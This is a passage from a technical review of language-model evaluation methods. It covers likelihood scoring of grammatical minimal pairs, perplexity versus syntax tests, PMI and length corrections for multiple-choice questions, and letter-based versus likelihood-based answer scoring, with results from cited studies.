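The first term is how much the error itself lowers the sentence's probability, which is what the linguist wants to measure. The second term compares how common the good sentence's message is with how common the messages are that the bad sentence might have been meant to express. If the messages are the same, the second term is zero, and the message's frequency doesn't matter.

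The smallest example in the paper combines "The" or "A" with "moon" or "moons" and "emerge" or "emerges" to make eight strings. Three are grammatical: "The moon emerges", "A moon emerges" and "The moons emerge". People write about one moon far more often than about several, and GPT-2, a 2019 model from OpenAI, gave the ungrammatical "The moon emerge" a higher probability than "The moons emerge".

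To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an error has a probability of 0.01 and there are 10 possible errors, so the first term is ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats. Suppose also that messages about one moon are 5,000 times as common as messages about several. "The moon emerge" is one error away from both "The moon emerges" and "The moons emerge". Its log probability is 6.9 nats lower than that of "The moon emerges" but 1.6 nats higher than that of "The moons emerge". The first term is the same in both pairs, but the second term is −8.5 when the good sentence is "The moons emerge". A one-word difference therefore doesn't guarantee that a pair is well matched, even though Hu, Wilcox and colleagues count both of these among the minimal pairs in their example.

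Loosely matched pairs are a worse test of grammar because their sentences can differ in likelihood for other reasons. "Cordelia went to the store herself" is grammatical and "He went to the store herself" is not, but "He" is a far more common subject than "Cordelia". A model that assigns a higher likelihood to the second sentence may still have learned the rule for "herself".

The weakest assumption is that the error rate is constant. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues acknowledge that people probably make errors more often in a sentence with three nested clauses than in a simple one. When an error is very common, ε is large and the margin shrinks, so a model that accurately reproduces what people write will appear to have learned the rule less well.

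### Tests on 280,000 pairs

The framework makes three predictions, which Hu, Wilcox and colleagues tested on about 280,000 English and Chinese sentence pairs from existing collections. They used GPT-2 and the much larger Llama-3-70B for English, and a Chinese GPT-2 and a Chinese version of Llama-3-8B for Chinese.

The framework predicts that the probabilities of the two sentences in a pair rise and fall together across pairs, because the two sentences share a message. If likelihood depended on grammar alone, all ungrammatical sentences would have about the same tiny probability. The correlation was strong in both languages, and it generally weakened as the two sentences moved apart in meaning, which the researchers measured by comparing numerical representations of the sentences from a separate model. But a strong correlation would probably appear even if the framework were wrong, because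 two sentences that share most of their words also share most of the terms in their log-probabilities, and long sentences have low totals whether or not they are grammatical.

The comparison with human judgments is more informative. In several earlier studies, volunteers rated single sentences for acceptability on a seven-point scale. The framework predicts that the difference between the ratings of the two sentences in a pair should follow the difference between the sentences' log-probabilities, since the plausibility of the message cancels from both. The researchers dropped the quarter of pairs whose wording differed most and found the predicted correlation in both English and Chinese. The framework also predicts that the correlation weakens as pairs become less well matched. This happened in English, but there was no clear sign of it in Chinese. The Chinese result counts only slightly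 against the framework, because the Chinese collection has only 213 pairs and a narrower range of differences in meaning.

The third prediction is that likelihood will separate good sentences from bad ones poorly once the pairs are broken up. To test it, the researchers pooled all the sentences and computed the area under the ROC curve, or AUC. This is the chance that a randomly chosen good sentence scores higher than a randomly chosen bad one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. They tried five scores, including total log-probability, average log-probability per token, and versions that correct for how common the words are. None had an AUC above 0.75, while the same models got about 80 percent of the matched pairs right.

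### Should one threshold be enough?

Poor separation between the likelihoods of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences is also the main evidence for critics of likelihood scoring. The dispute began when Dentella, Günther and Leivada asked three language models directly whether sentences were grammatical and found accuracy close to chance. Jennifer Hu and other researchers then rescored the material by likelihood and concluded that the models agreed with people on key constructions. Leivada, Günther and Dentella (2024), in *Reply to Hu et al*, objected that this holds people and models to different standards, because people can judge a sentence without comparing it with another. If likelihood tracked grammar, grammatical sentences should score above some threshold and ungrammatical ones below it.

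On two test sets, one of them BLiMP, the best possible threshold on total log-probability correctly classified only 55 to 61 percent of sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical across 13 open models. *Language in Vivo vs. in Silico* (2024) adds that people, not the models, interpret a low probability as a sign of bad grammar.

No such threshold can exist for total likelihood. The probabilities of all strings add up to at most 1, so at most 1/p strings can have a probability of p or higher. If an ungrammatical sentence has a probability of one in a billion billion, then at most a billion billion strings are at least that probable. But a language with no limit on sentence length has infinitely many grammatical sentences, so all but a finite number of them must be less probable than the ungrammatical one. We therefore learn nothing about a particular model by failing to find a threshold. This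 argument doesn't apply to per-token averages, which did separate the sentences somewhat better, though still poorly.

Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, scored the sentences in the Dutch counterpart of BLiMP by average log-probability per token. With Google's Gemma-2-9B, the grammatical sentence scored higher than its matched ungrammatical sentence in 86 percent of pairs, but higher than a randomly chosen ungrammatical sentence only 63 percent of the time. The second figure is the AUC, which is forced-choice accuracy when the options are paired at random. The two figures are therefore on the same scale, and matching alone accounts for the 23-point difference.

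These results don't decide between the two sides, since both expect poor separation. The critics take it as a sign that the models have no notion of grammar apart from likelihood, while the framework's proponents attribute it to mixing sentences with different messages. Wang and colleagues looked inside the models for evidence that doesn't depend on likelihood. They took 50,000 ordinary sentences, made corrupted copies of them by inserting, deleting or shuffling words, and trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell the two apart from the model's internal activations at the last token. The probe beat likelihood on three English collections of human-labelled sentences, including BLiMP. It did worse than likelihood on sentences that were all grammatical but differed in plausibility, which suggests that it responded mainly to grammar.

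Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models*, reached a similar result with an even simpler method. They averaged a model's internal numbers separately for grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, then sorted new sentences by their position along the direction from one average to the other. This worked in a wide range of the 25 models they examined, which had between 14 million and 14 billion parameters (adjustable numbers set in training). It also worked on kinds of error not included in the averages and, to some degree, in other languages.

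Critics are right that the likelihood of a single sentence is a bad measure of its grammaticality. Their case that models lack the distinction between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences is weaker, because a probe can recover it without paired sentences. But a probe shows only that the information is present, and the model may make little use of it when predicting text. On the Dutch pairs, plain likelihood outperformed the probe in all four models tested, so there is little reason to prefer a probe when a well-matched pair is available.

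### Lower perplexity, weaker grammar

*A Systematic Assessment of Syntactic Generalization in Neural Language Models* (Hu, Gauthier and colleagues, 2020) provides the best-known evidence that perplexity and grammar tests can rank models in opposite orders. Hu and colleagues trained five kinds of model on four nested collections of newspaper text, containing 1, 5, 14 and 42 million tokens, which gave 20 combinations. Two of the five kinds were LSTMs, which read one word at a time and keep a running memory, and one of these had a built-in bias towards nested phrases. The third was a recurrent neural network grammar (RNNG), which predicts a sentence together with its syntax tree. The others were a GPT-2 trained from scratch and a 5-gram model, which predicts each word from only the previous four.

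The researchers tested grammar with 34 suites of typically 20 to 30 items, which are stricter than BLiMP's pairs. Most items have four versions of a sentence, and the test uses only the model's surprisal (negative log-probability) at the word or phrase where the rule matters. In one suite, readers stumble at "found" in "The child kicked in the chaos found her way back home" because they have taken "kicked" to be the main verb. Replacing "kicked" with "forgotten" removes the ambiguity, and so does writing "who was kicked". A model passes the item only if each change lowers the surprisal of "found", and if "forgotten" lowers it less when "who was" is present. Random guessing would pass about 25 percent of items.

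All the models had the same test text for perplexity:

| Perplexity | 1M tokens | 5M tokens | 14M tokens | 42M tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 98.2 | 65.5 | 59.1 | 57.1 |
| LSTM biased towards nesting | 71.8 | 54.0 | 56.4 | 56.4 |
| RNNG | 122.5 | 86.7 | 71.1 | 69.6 |
| GPT-2 | 529.9 | 183.1 | 37.0 | 32.1 |
| 5-gram | 240.2 | 158.6 | 125.6 | 106.1 |

The RNNG's perplexity was 20 to 32 percent higher than the plain LSTM's at every size, but its average score on the grammar suites across the four sizes was clearly better. Perplexity and grammar scores also disagreed for GPT-2. The version in the table split text into word pieces using the vocabulary of OpenAI's original model, which had seen far more text. When the researchers retrained GPT-2 on whole words, its perplexity was still good but its grammar score dropped sharply.

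The two measures agreed at the extremes. The 5-gram model, which had high perplexity, never scored appreciably above chance on grammar. GPT-2 had the worst grammar scores of the neural models on the two smaller collections and the best on the two larger ones, and its perplexity followed the same pattern. The measures disagreed on models whose losses were within about 0.3 nats per word of each other, as one would expect if the words that test a rule make up only a small part of the text.

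The RNNG's result calls for some caution because the model learned from sentences that a parser had already labelled with syntax trees, which gave it information about grammar that the LSTM never received. The researchers also estimated its word probabilities by following only the most promising trees. Leaving out the others can only lower a sentence's total probability, so part of the RNNG's high perplexity may come from the approximation. Comparing perplexities along a row of the table is also unsafe, because every model except GPT-2 had a larger vocabulary when trained on a larger collection, and a larger vocabulary can raise perplexity on the same test text. This problem doesn't affect the comparison between LSTM and RNNG within a column.

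A later study found no general advantage for models with built-in structure. *Understanding Syntactic Generalization in Structure-inducing Language Models* (Arps, Sajjad and Kallmeyer, 2025) compared a plain transformer with three models that infer sentence structure without labelled trees. Each model had about 15 million parameters and was trained on about 100 million tokens of English. The transformer got 76.3 percent of BLiMP right, and the other three got 73.5, 72.4 and 69.8 percent. It also beat two of the three on pseudo-perplexity, a variant of perplexity that scores each token with the words on both sides visible, so the two measures agreed in those two comparisons.

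The models ranked differently on artificial languages made of nested brackets. One of the structured models, GPST, had the highest accuracy on strings longer than any in its training data, and its accuracy fell the least when matching brackets were far apart. So built-in structure seems to help with long-range nesting, though not enough to show in an average over ordinary English contrasts. The 2020 result still shows that a ranking disagreement can happen in a controlled experiment. But it comes from small models trained on newspaper text, one of which was also trained with labelled trees, so it is poor evidence of how often this happens among today's models.

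### Does the deciding word decide?

In a well-made pair, the word that breaks the rule should account for most of the difference in perplexity between the sentences. Prins, Punzo and colleagues (2026) checked this token by token in *Is my model perplexed for the right reason?*, using four open models with between 3 and 7 billion parameters. They took pairs from two BLiMP sets, such as "Katherine can't help herself" and "Katherine can't help himself", and wrote a prompt that presented the grammatical sentence as correct and the other as faulty. A second prompt swapped the two sentences. They then measured how much of the difference in perplexity between the prompts came from the deciding words.

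On the BLiMP sets, these words explained at most half of the difference. Accuracy did not rise with the share they explained, so a model could choose the right prompt nearly every time even when most of the difference came from elsewhere. Prins and colleagues conclude that the models rely on cues other than the expected ones, and that accuracy overstates how well they know grammar.

The measurements support a weaker conclusion. Even in a model that applies the rule perfectly, some of the shift will fall on other words, as in the cabinet example. The effect is larger here because swapping the two sentences within a prompt changes the context of nearly every token. The deciding words also had consistently more influence than the rest. Still, the result is a good reason to check where the margin comes from before concluding that a model applies a rule.

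### From pairs to the whole model

A model's score on one kind of pair does not show how good the model is in general. *BLiMPPI* (Güven, Rogers and colleagues, October 2026) tests words like "anymore" and "ever", which usually need a negative or a question nearby. "She does not drink milk anymore" is acceptable, but "She drinks milk anymore" is not, at least in standard English. The benchmark has 12,866 such pairs in 33 languages, most of them adapted from real sentences. Many of the bad sentences are shorter than their partners because they lack the negation. Total likelihood would have favoured them, so the researchers compared perplexity instead.

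| Model | Average accuracy over 33 languages |
|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 97.9% |
| Goldfish, 1 GB of text per language | 94.8% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 94.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 88.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 88.5% |
| Goldfish, 100 MB of text per language | 86.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 85.4% |
| 5-gram | 63.2% |

The Goldfish models are small, and each is trained on one language. With 100 MB of text they matched general-purpose models of 8 to 14 billion parameters, and with 1 GB they matched one of 70 billion. In English, the large models scored over 98 percent and the 100 MB Goldfish model 86.3 percent, but in Icelandic the 100 MB Goldfish model scored 76.6 percent and Qwen3-14B only 57.4. The scores seem to reflect how much of each language a model saw in training, and they are not a good reason to choose a Goldfish model over Qwen3-14B for general work.

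The averages are rough, since Indonesian, with 6 pairs, counts as much as Russian, with 4,199. Native speakers checked samples in 17 languages, and in 9.6 percent of their judgments they found that a pair did not show the intended contrast. The rate in the whole benchmark was probably lower, because one third of each sample was meant to consist of the pairs that models had got most badly wrong. The researchers then corrected or dropped the flagged pairs.

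Matched pairs can also mislead about what a model will write. Vamvas and Sennrich (2021) showed this in *On the Limits of Minimal Pairs in Contrastive Evaluation* by testing English-to-German translation systems for errors that the systems hardly ever make, such as replacing a noun with *Ding* ("thing") or using the genitive case after prepositions that require the dative. For each error, they paired correct human translations with faulty copies. They tested a large system and a smaller one trained on the large system's output.

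| Right choices by the smaller system | Pairs from human translations | Pairs from machine translations |
|---|---|---|
| *Ding* for a noun | 94.7% | 98.7% |
| Genitive for dative | 91.2% | 99.6% |
| Dropped negative prefix | 78.3% | 93.9% |
| Omitted clause | 71.3% | 86.3% |

The smaller system hardly ever uses the wrong case when it translates such sentences, although its results on the pairs based on human translations would predict an error rate of almost 9 percent. The two measures disagree because the system would not have written either version. On average, the version it preferred in the human-based *Ding* pairs had a log-probability 2.5 nats per token below that of its own best translation, which makes each token about 12 times less probable. Its preference between two such unlikely strings is weak evidence of what it would write. In pairs based on machine translations, the gap was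 only 0.7 nats, and the false alarms nearly disappeared. Translation systems do make the last two errors in the table, and for those, accuracy also rose but stayed well below 100 percent.

Vamvas and Sennrich therefore recommend building pairs from machine-generated text when the aim is to predict what a system will write. Human-written pairs are still useful for testing how a system handles unfamiliar wording, such as a term the user insists on. Either way, the score covers only the contrast the pairs were built to test, and supporting a claim about a model's free writing also requires samples of that writing.

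## The same model and questions under different scoring

Most multiple-choice tests don't use matched pairs. Their options differ in length, wording and how common their words are, and scoring methods vary in how they handle these differences. Several research groups have kept the model and the questions fixed and changed only the scoring method. Some of the resulting gaps exceed 30 percentage points, and a few pairs of models swapped places in the rankings.

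### One answer, several wordings

CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, contains the question "A human wants to submerge himself in water, what should he use?" The options are "coffee cup", "whirlpool bath", "cup" and "puddle". Someone who thinks of a bathtub can read the options and choose "whirlpool bath". In likelihood comparison, the prompt leaves out the list, so the model spreads its probability over every string that could follow the question. "Bathtub", "tub" and "whirlpool bath" all express the right idea, but probability that goes to one of them isn't available to the others. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) named this problem in *Surface Form Competition*.

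The numbers in this example are invented:

| Answer | On the list? | Probability after the question | Probability without the question | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bathtub | no | 0.40 | 0.0005 | 800 |
| tub | no | 0.12 | 0.0001 | 1,200 |
| whirlpool bath | yes | 0.01 | 0.00001 | 1,000 |
| puddle | yes | 0.02 | 0.0002 | 100 |
| cup | yes | 0.005 | 0.0005 | 10 |
| coffee cup | yes | 0.001 | 0.0001 | 10 |

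The model puts 0.53 on the three kinds of bath, yet likelihood comparison picks "puddle", because 0.02 is more than 0.01. Holtzman and colleagues correct for this by dividing each option's probability by its probability without the question:

PMI = ln [P(option | question) ÷ P(option | short prompt)]

PMI stands for pointwise mutual information, which measures how much more probable one thing becomes given another. The short prompt is a fragment such as "? the answer is:", which indicates what kind of text comes next. GPT-2 and its larger successor GPT-3 gave erratic estimates without any context. "Whirlpool bath" is a rare phrase, but the question makes it 1,000 times as probable and makes "puddle" 100 times as probable, so PMI chooses correctly. "Bathtub" would have scored about as well if the test's author had listed it.

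By Bayes' rule, the ratio in the formula equals P(question | option) ÷ P(question). P(question) is the same for every option, so PMI in effect picks the option that makes the question most probable. It therefore compares probabilities of one fixed string, the question, instead of several competing strings. However, this introduces a different bias, against answers that fit many questions, because the probability given such an answer is spread across all of those questions.

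Holtzman and colleagues tested the PMI correction on eight GPT-2 and GPT-3 models and 16 test sets. Depending on the model, PMI had the best or joint best accuracy on 62 to 87 percent of the sets. With the largest GPT-3, accuracy on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, was 33.2 percent by total likelihood, 43.8 percent by likelihood per token and 58.0 percent by PMI. On HellaSwag, the test of plausible continuations, the accuracies were 57.6, 77.2 and 53.5 percent. PMI is therefore a good first choice for a new test, but it can score more than 20 points below the best method.

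Higher accuracy alone doesn't prove that competition between wordings was the cause. To check, the researchers used COPA, a set of questions about cause and effect. One item asks whether "The bar closed because" should continue with "it was crowded" or "it was 3 AM". GPT-3 gives the first a higher probability. Its log-probability for "it was 3 AM" is about −16, but for the nearly identical "it was 3:30 AM" it is about −20. The researchers then reversed the items, so that the model always scored the same string, "the bar closed", after each possible cause, such as "It was 3 AM so". The log-probability of "the bar closed" is about −12 after either clock time.

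They conclude that competition is the main reason plain likelihood does worse than PMI, but their table supports this only weakly. Reversing the items raised plain likelihood's accuracy for four of the eight models, lowered it for three and left one unchanged. The average gain was 0.7 points, compared with 2.9 points for PMI on the original items. The reversed sentences are less natural, which may hide part of the benefit, but competition explains the 3:30 AM example much better than it explains the averages.

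### When competition can change the answer

Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, worked out a limit on the damage. Let S be the total probability of all the listed options. Other wordings can hold at most 1 − S. Even if all of that belonged to the second-placed option, it could not overtake the first when

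1 − S < P(first option) − P(second option)

If "whirlpool bath" has probability 0.55 and "puddle" has 0.35, the remaining 0.10 is too small to overturn the lead of 0.20. In the table above, the listed options total only 0.036, so the remaining 0.964 could overturn any lead among them.

The simplest way to raise S is to show the model the options. Wiegreffe and colleagues tested six models on CommonsenseQA, OpenBookQA and MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects. Three were base models, trained only to predict the next token, and three had further training, mostly in following instructions. On MMLU, showing the options without the question raised S from about 0 to 67 percent on average but accuracy by only 5.9 points. Adding the question raised S by 3 points and accuracy by 11.9. A model can see from the options which strings count as answers, but it needs the question to identify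 the right one.

More probability on the options doesn't guarantee more right answers. Across prompts, the rank correlation between S and MMLU accuracy was −0.84 for two base models, the smaller GPT-3 and OPT 30B, and close to +1 for the two strongest models, FLAN-T5 and text-davinci-003. The two base models did best when the prompt gave the question without the options. PMI always helped with prompts that left the options out, but it usually hurt the strongest models. Wiegreffe and colleagues recommend leaving out the options and correcting the probabilities for base models, and showing lettered options without correction for instruction-tuned ones.

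### Options of different lengths

Dividing by the number of tokens and dividing by the number of bytes offset total likelihood's bias towards short options in different ways. Suppose a model scores three answers to "How does heat reach the handle of a metal spoon in hot soup?", again with invented log-probabilities. The byte counts include the space before each answer.

| Option | Tokens | Bytes | Total | Per token | Per byte |
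|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| steam | 1 | 6 | **−4.0** | −4.0 | −0.67 |
| by the air | 3 | 11 | −6.0 | **−2.0** | −0.55 |
| thermal conduction | 2 | 19 | −7.0 | −3.5 | **−0.37** |

Each method picks a different answer. Dividing by the number of tokens favors options made of many short, predictable words, while dividing by the number of bytes favors long words. Neither has a strong theoretical justification. Holtzman and colleagues suggest that length may stand in for PMI's denominator. Tokenizers tend to produce tokens of similar frequency, so the number of tokens roughly tracks how improbable a string is without the question as context.

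The most thorough comparison of these corrections comes from Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *OLMES*, an evaluation standard from the Allen Institute for AI. They ran 15 base models, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, on ten tests, with five worked examples in every prompt. These are the average accuracies over the 15 models:

| Test | Total | Per token | Per character | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
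| ARC-Challenge | 43.7% | 46.4% | 47.3% | 49.0% |
| OpenBookQA | 33.0% | 44.2% | 42.5% | 54.1% |
| HellaSwag | 57.5% | 73.0% | 74.5% | 61.2% |
| PIQA | 76.8% | 77.3% | 77.6% | 64.1% |
| BoolQ | 77.4% | 77.4% | 77.8% | 70.5% |

PMI scored highest on OpenBookQA for all 15 models, and dividing by character count scored highest on HellaSwag for all 15. On PIQA, PMI was at least 12 points worse than every other method. Choosing the method with the highest accuracy can be a mistake, as on BoolQ, where the only answers are "yes" and "no". Each is a single token, so there is no length to correct for. Dividing by character count still helps some models, but only because "yes" has one more letter than "no", which raises its score regardless of the question.

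The correction can also reorder models. On BoolQ, Llama 3 8B scored 87.5 percent and Llama 2 7B scored 86.1 percent with plain likelihood, but with PMI they scored 67.0 and 80.5 percent. The OLMES standard sets one method for each test in advance. It uses PMI where correct answers tend to be unusual phrases, divides by the number of characters where options are long, and applies no correction to BoolQ. On average, these choices gave scores within about one point of the best method for each model. WinoGrande also needs no correction, because its options go into the prompt and the model scores the same ending after each, as in the reversed COPA items.

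### Letters or likelihood

Option letters avoid the problems of wording and length, but they work only if the model can connect each letter with its option. Robinson, Rytting and Wingate call this skill symbol binding in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering*. They test it by showing a model the same question with its options in every possible order and counting how often it picks its most frequent answer. GPT-3 often failed. In one example it chose "A" both when A was pizza and when A was French beans.

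On OpenBookQA, GPT-3 scored 57.4 percent with the best form of likelihood comparison and 41.4 percent with letters. Two models that OpenAI had trained further from GPT-3 scored higher with letters. InstructGPT, trained to follow instructions, went from 58.4 to 77.4 percent, and Codex, trained on computer code, from 65.6 to 83.0. The three models ranked in the same order under both methods, but InstructGPT's lead over GPT-3 grew from 1 point to 36, so the measured benefit of the extra training depended heavily on the scoring method.

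The researchers compared the two methods for Codex on 20 datasets. With several worked examples in the prompt, answering by letter was 9.7 points more accurate on average, and 44 points more accurate on Cosmos QA, where the answers contain irregular spacing. To test whether unusual text caused the gap, they randomly changed the capitalisation of the options in three other tests. Accuracy fell by an average of 12.4 points when comparing likelihoods and 1.3 points when answering by letter. The likelihood scores depended on how the answers were written as well as whether they were right.

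Gu and colleagues show that the balance between scoring methods shifts with the strength of the model. The figures are averages over the ten tests, on which random guessing would score about 33 percent.

| Model | Option letters | Likelihood comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B | 33.8% | 66.9% |
| StableLM2-1.6B | 58.1% | 63.4% |
| Llama 2 7B | 55.7% | 68.8% |
| Llama 2 13B | 67.8% | 71.4% |
| OLMo-7B-0424 | 68.9% | 68.0% |
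| Llama 3 8B | 74.7% | 71.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 87.9% | 77.8% |

Falcon-7B is at chance with letters, though its likelihood score shows that it has learned a good deal. StableLM2-1.6B scores 24 points higher than Falcon-7B with letters but 3.5 points lower by likelihood. OLMo-7B-0424 and Llama 2 13B also swap places between the two methods. Likelihood comparison, in turn, limits how high strong models can score. Llama 3 70B got 93.7 percent on ARC-Challenge with letters and 69.0 percent by likelihood, partly because likelihood comparison scores each answer separately, and an option such as "none of the above" makes no sense without the others.

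The same shift happens within a single training run. Gu and colleagues tested saved copies of OLMo-7B-0424 on MMLU. Its letter score stayed at chance for about the first 400 billion training tokens, while its likelihood score was already rising. The letter score then rose sharply, ending up well above the likelihood score, which levelled off. A developer who tracked only the letter score would have missed the early progress.

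Published scores often don't make clear which scoring method was used. On ARC-Challenge, an early public leaderboard used likelihood and reported 59.4 percent for Llama 2 13B and 60.2 for Llama 3 8B, nearly a tie. Meta, which makes both models, used letters and reported 67.6 and 78.6, an 11-point lead for Llama 3 8B. Both used 25 worked examples, so the usual label "25-shot ARC-Challenge" fits either pair of scores.

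Under the OLMES standard, evaluators run both formats and report the higher score for each model and test. The Allen Institute's own *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) follows this rule. The rule is a sensible way to measure a base model's knowledge, since it doesn't lower Falcon-7B's score for its trouble with answer letters or Llama 3 70B's for the limits of likelihood comparison. But two scores in one column may come from different methods, so the OLMES tables mark the letter scores.

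### Newer models

The split by type of question persists in newer models. *Models Know Models Best* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2026) compared both formats on 22 models from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Mistral families, without worked examples. Averaged over the models, accuracy was higher with letters by 36.3 points on ARC-Challenge, 29.7 on CommonsenseQA and 23.5 on MMLU. It was higher with likelihood by 36.4 points on HellaSwag, 17.8 on PIQA and 7.5 on WinoGrande. Questions in the first group often ask "which of the following", so the model needs the options in its prompt. Those in the second ask for the natural continuation of a text, which base models learn to predict.

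Two of Lee and colleagues' choices made these gaps larger. They divided each answer's likelihood score by its number of tokens on every test, although PMI had added about 10 points on OpenBookQA for the OLMES models. They also averaged over models of very different sizes, and the HellaSwag gap had almost closed for a strong model in the OLMES results. With five examples in the prompt, Llama 3 70B scored 89.1 percent with letters and 89.5 by likelihood. Lee and colleagues found that worked examples narrowed the gaps too, but even ten often didn't bring the weaker format up to the better one.

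They also trained a small classifier to choose the format for each question, and reported gains of 5.7 to 7.4 points over the better single format on HellaSwag, WinoGrande and PIQA. These gains are doubtful because the classifier's input includes the index of the correct answer. If a model tends to pick the letter A, the classifier can send questions whose answer is A to the letter format, where the model is likely to get them right. Qwen3 0.6B scored about 53 percent on WinoGrande, which has two options per question, and 81 percent with the classifier. A model that scores so close to chance is unlikely to have had that much hidden knowledge.

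The largest recent comparison, *Likelihood Ranking doesn't Scale Like Prompting in LLMs* (Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues, 2026), tested 95 models of 0.1 to 104 billion parameters on 88,910 questions from ten datasets, using two methods. In the first, the tested model did not see the list of options. A language model rewrote every option as a full statement, such as "The capital of Australia is Canberra", and the researchers counted the statement with the lowest perplexity as the tested model's choice. In the second, they showed each model the question with its lettered options and read the answer it wrote.

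Accuracy on the statements rose slowly with model size and was nearly the same for base and instruction-tuned models, while accuracy on the written answers rose steeply. Small models did better on the statements, and large models did much better when they saw the question. This switch happened at a smaller size for instruction-tuned models. Two models that are close on statements may be far apart on written answers, so the ranking of models can change.

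In a control on 51 of the models, the researchers put the question and all the options in the prompt, then scored each option's likelihood. These scores rose with model size much as the scores for written answers did, and the two slopes did not differ significantly. This doesn't show that the methods are the same, and across models the two scores correlated only moderately, at 0.54. Still, the result suggests that much of the gain in larger models comes from seeing the options together, and less from writing an answer rather than having its probability measured.

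Bondielli and colleagues also report that the best and second-best statements have almost equal perplexity, and take this as a sign that the models' preferences are weak. But the perplexities are close partly because perplexity averages over every token, including the words the statements share. If two 20-token statements differ by 2 nats in total, one is 7.4 times as probable as the other, but their perplexities differ by only about 10 percent.

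### What the model actually writes

Users see a model's written answer, not its probabilities, so several groups have checked whether the first-letter score predicts that answer. *My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma et al., 2024) compared the two for six chat models on MMLU, shuffling the options ten times per question.

| Model | Questions where the two choices differ | Accuracy, written answer | Accuracy, first-token probability |
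|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 15.1% | 52.0% | 51.2% |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 10.2% | 53.6% | 53.2% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 9.0% | 66.3% | 65.9% |
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4% | 41.0% | 34.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.3% | 47.6% | 40.2% |
| Llama 2 70B | 13.2% | 55.6% | 53.9% |

Llama 2 7B wrote a different answer from the one its first token suggested on half the questions, but its accuracy under the two methods differed by only 6.1 points. Many of the mismatches have no net effect on accuracy, because both answers are wrong or because a right answer lost on one question is offset by one gained on another. The six models rank in the same order under both methods. First-token scoring is therefore tolerable for ranking these models on MMLU, but it is a poor way to predict Llama 2 7B's answer to a given question.

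The mismatch can arise when a chat model opens with "Sure" or declines to answer, because the letter probabilities at the first position then describe a reply the model would not have given. Llama 2 7B, for example, refused every MMLU question on moral scenarios. The prompt can also distort the first token. When Wang and colleagues gave a format example that ended in "Answer: C", the first-token method chose C about 85 percent of the time for Llama 2 70B on a set of opinion questions, while the model's written answers were spread more evenly. A follow-up, *Look at the Text* (2024), found that written answers were also more robust to changes in the prompt, except in a model whose first token and text already agreed.

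*Beyond Probabilities* (Lyu, Wu and Aji, 2024) reports cases where the ranking does change. It tests ten models on MMLU, on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, and on Belebele, a reading test. On MMLU, Mistral-7B beat Llama 2 13B by 52.8 to 41.7 percent on written answers, but lost by 38.5 to 44.6 percent when scored on the likelihood of each option's letter. Mistral led again, 59.7 to 52.3 percent, when scored on the likelihood of each option's full text after a prompt that listed all the options.

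However, the reversal depends on the prompt. Gu and colleagues included five worked examples and measured letter scores on MMLU of 64.0 percent for Mistral-7B and 55.8 percent for Llama 2 13B. Lyu and colleagues included no examples, and their letter score for Mistral differed by 25 points, although both studies used the same method on the same test. Looking up the wrong token may have contributed to the difference. Gu and colleagues point out that this is an easy mistake because many tokenizers treat "A" after a space and "A" at the start of a line as different tokens.

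The score also depends on how researchers extract the choice from a written answer. Wang and colleagues labelled about 2,000 replies to opinion questions by hand and checked automatic methods against the labels. Simple string matching was right 55 percent of the time, a Mistral model given four examples 72 percent, and a Mistral model trained on 1,000 of the labelled replies 99 percent. Many published comparisons use some form of string matching. Bondielli and colleagues, for example, searched the first 15 tokens for a letter or an answer and counted any reply that contained several answers as an error. This works for models that reply with a bare letter, but it probably lowers the scores of small models that ramble, and so exaggerates how steeply written accuracy rises with size. Bondielli and colleagues cite *Right Answer, Wrong Score* (Molfese and colleagues, 2025), among other studies,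 on the fragility of prompted multiple-choice tests.

### Asking for a judgment

Evaluators can also describe the task to the model and ask for its judgement, as the critics did in the dispute over grammaticality. Jennifer Hu and Roger Levy argued in 2023 that prompting is no substitute for measuring probabilities. Wang and colleagues summarise this advice as applying to tasks that can easily be turned into a direct probability measurement. Minimal pairs meet that condition because the two strings are the whole task, but exam questions in law or medicine do not.

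*Do LLMs Know a Good Hypothesis When They See One?* (2026) extends the case for direct measurement to a harder task, ranking scientific hypotheses. It reports that scores computed from a model's logits ranked them better than the model's own prompted judgments. One score was the average loss per token on the text of the hypothesis, and another used the raw logits, to check that the softmax step was not producing the result. Bondielli and colleagues found the opposite for large models on multiple-choice questions, where prompting did much better than direct measurement. The two results are compatible if prompted judgments work best for comparing a short list of options and probabilities work best for grading long texts on a continuous scale, but no experiment has yet tested that explanation on the same items.

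### Models that reason first

All these comparisons concern models that answer at once. A model that reasons at length first writes a passage r, then its answer, and the probability of the answer is a sum over every passage it might have written:

P(answer | question) = sum over all r of P(r | question) × P(answer | question, r)

When a model reasons before answering, first-letter scoring reads the answer's probability while the reasoning passage r is still empty, so it measures what the model would say without thinking. The probability that accounts for reasoning is a sum over all possible passages, which are too many to enumerate. Evaluators can estimate that sum by letting the model reason many times and counting how often it gives each answer, which amounts to repeating generated-answer scoring. For such a model, likelihood comparison and generated answers therefore measure different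 states, one before reasoning and one after.

The evidence on how much this matters is thin. Bondielli and colleagues tried to exclude reasoning models from the 95 models they tested. In a small trial by Gu and colleagues, asking for step-by-step reasoning raised the MMLU scores of instruction-tuned models such as Llama 3.1 8B Instruct but tended to lower those of base models slightly. A comparison between a base model and a reasoning model therefore depends heavily on whether the test lets them reason step by step.

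## Comparisons across many models and training runs

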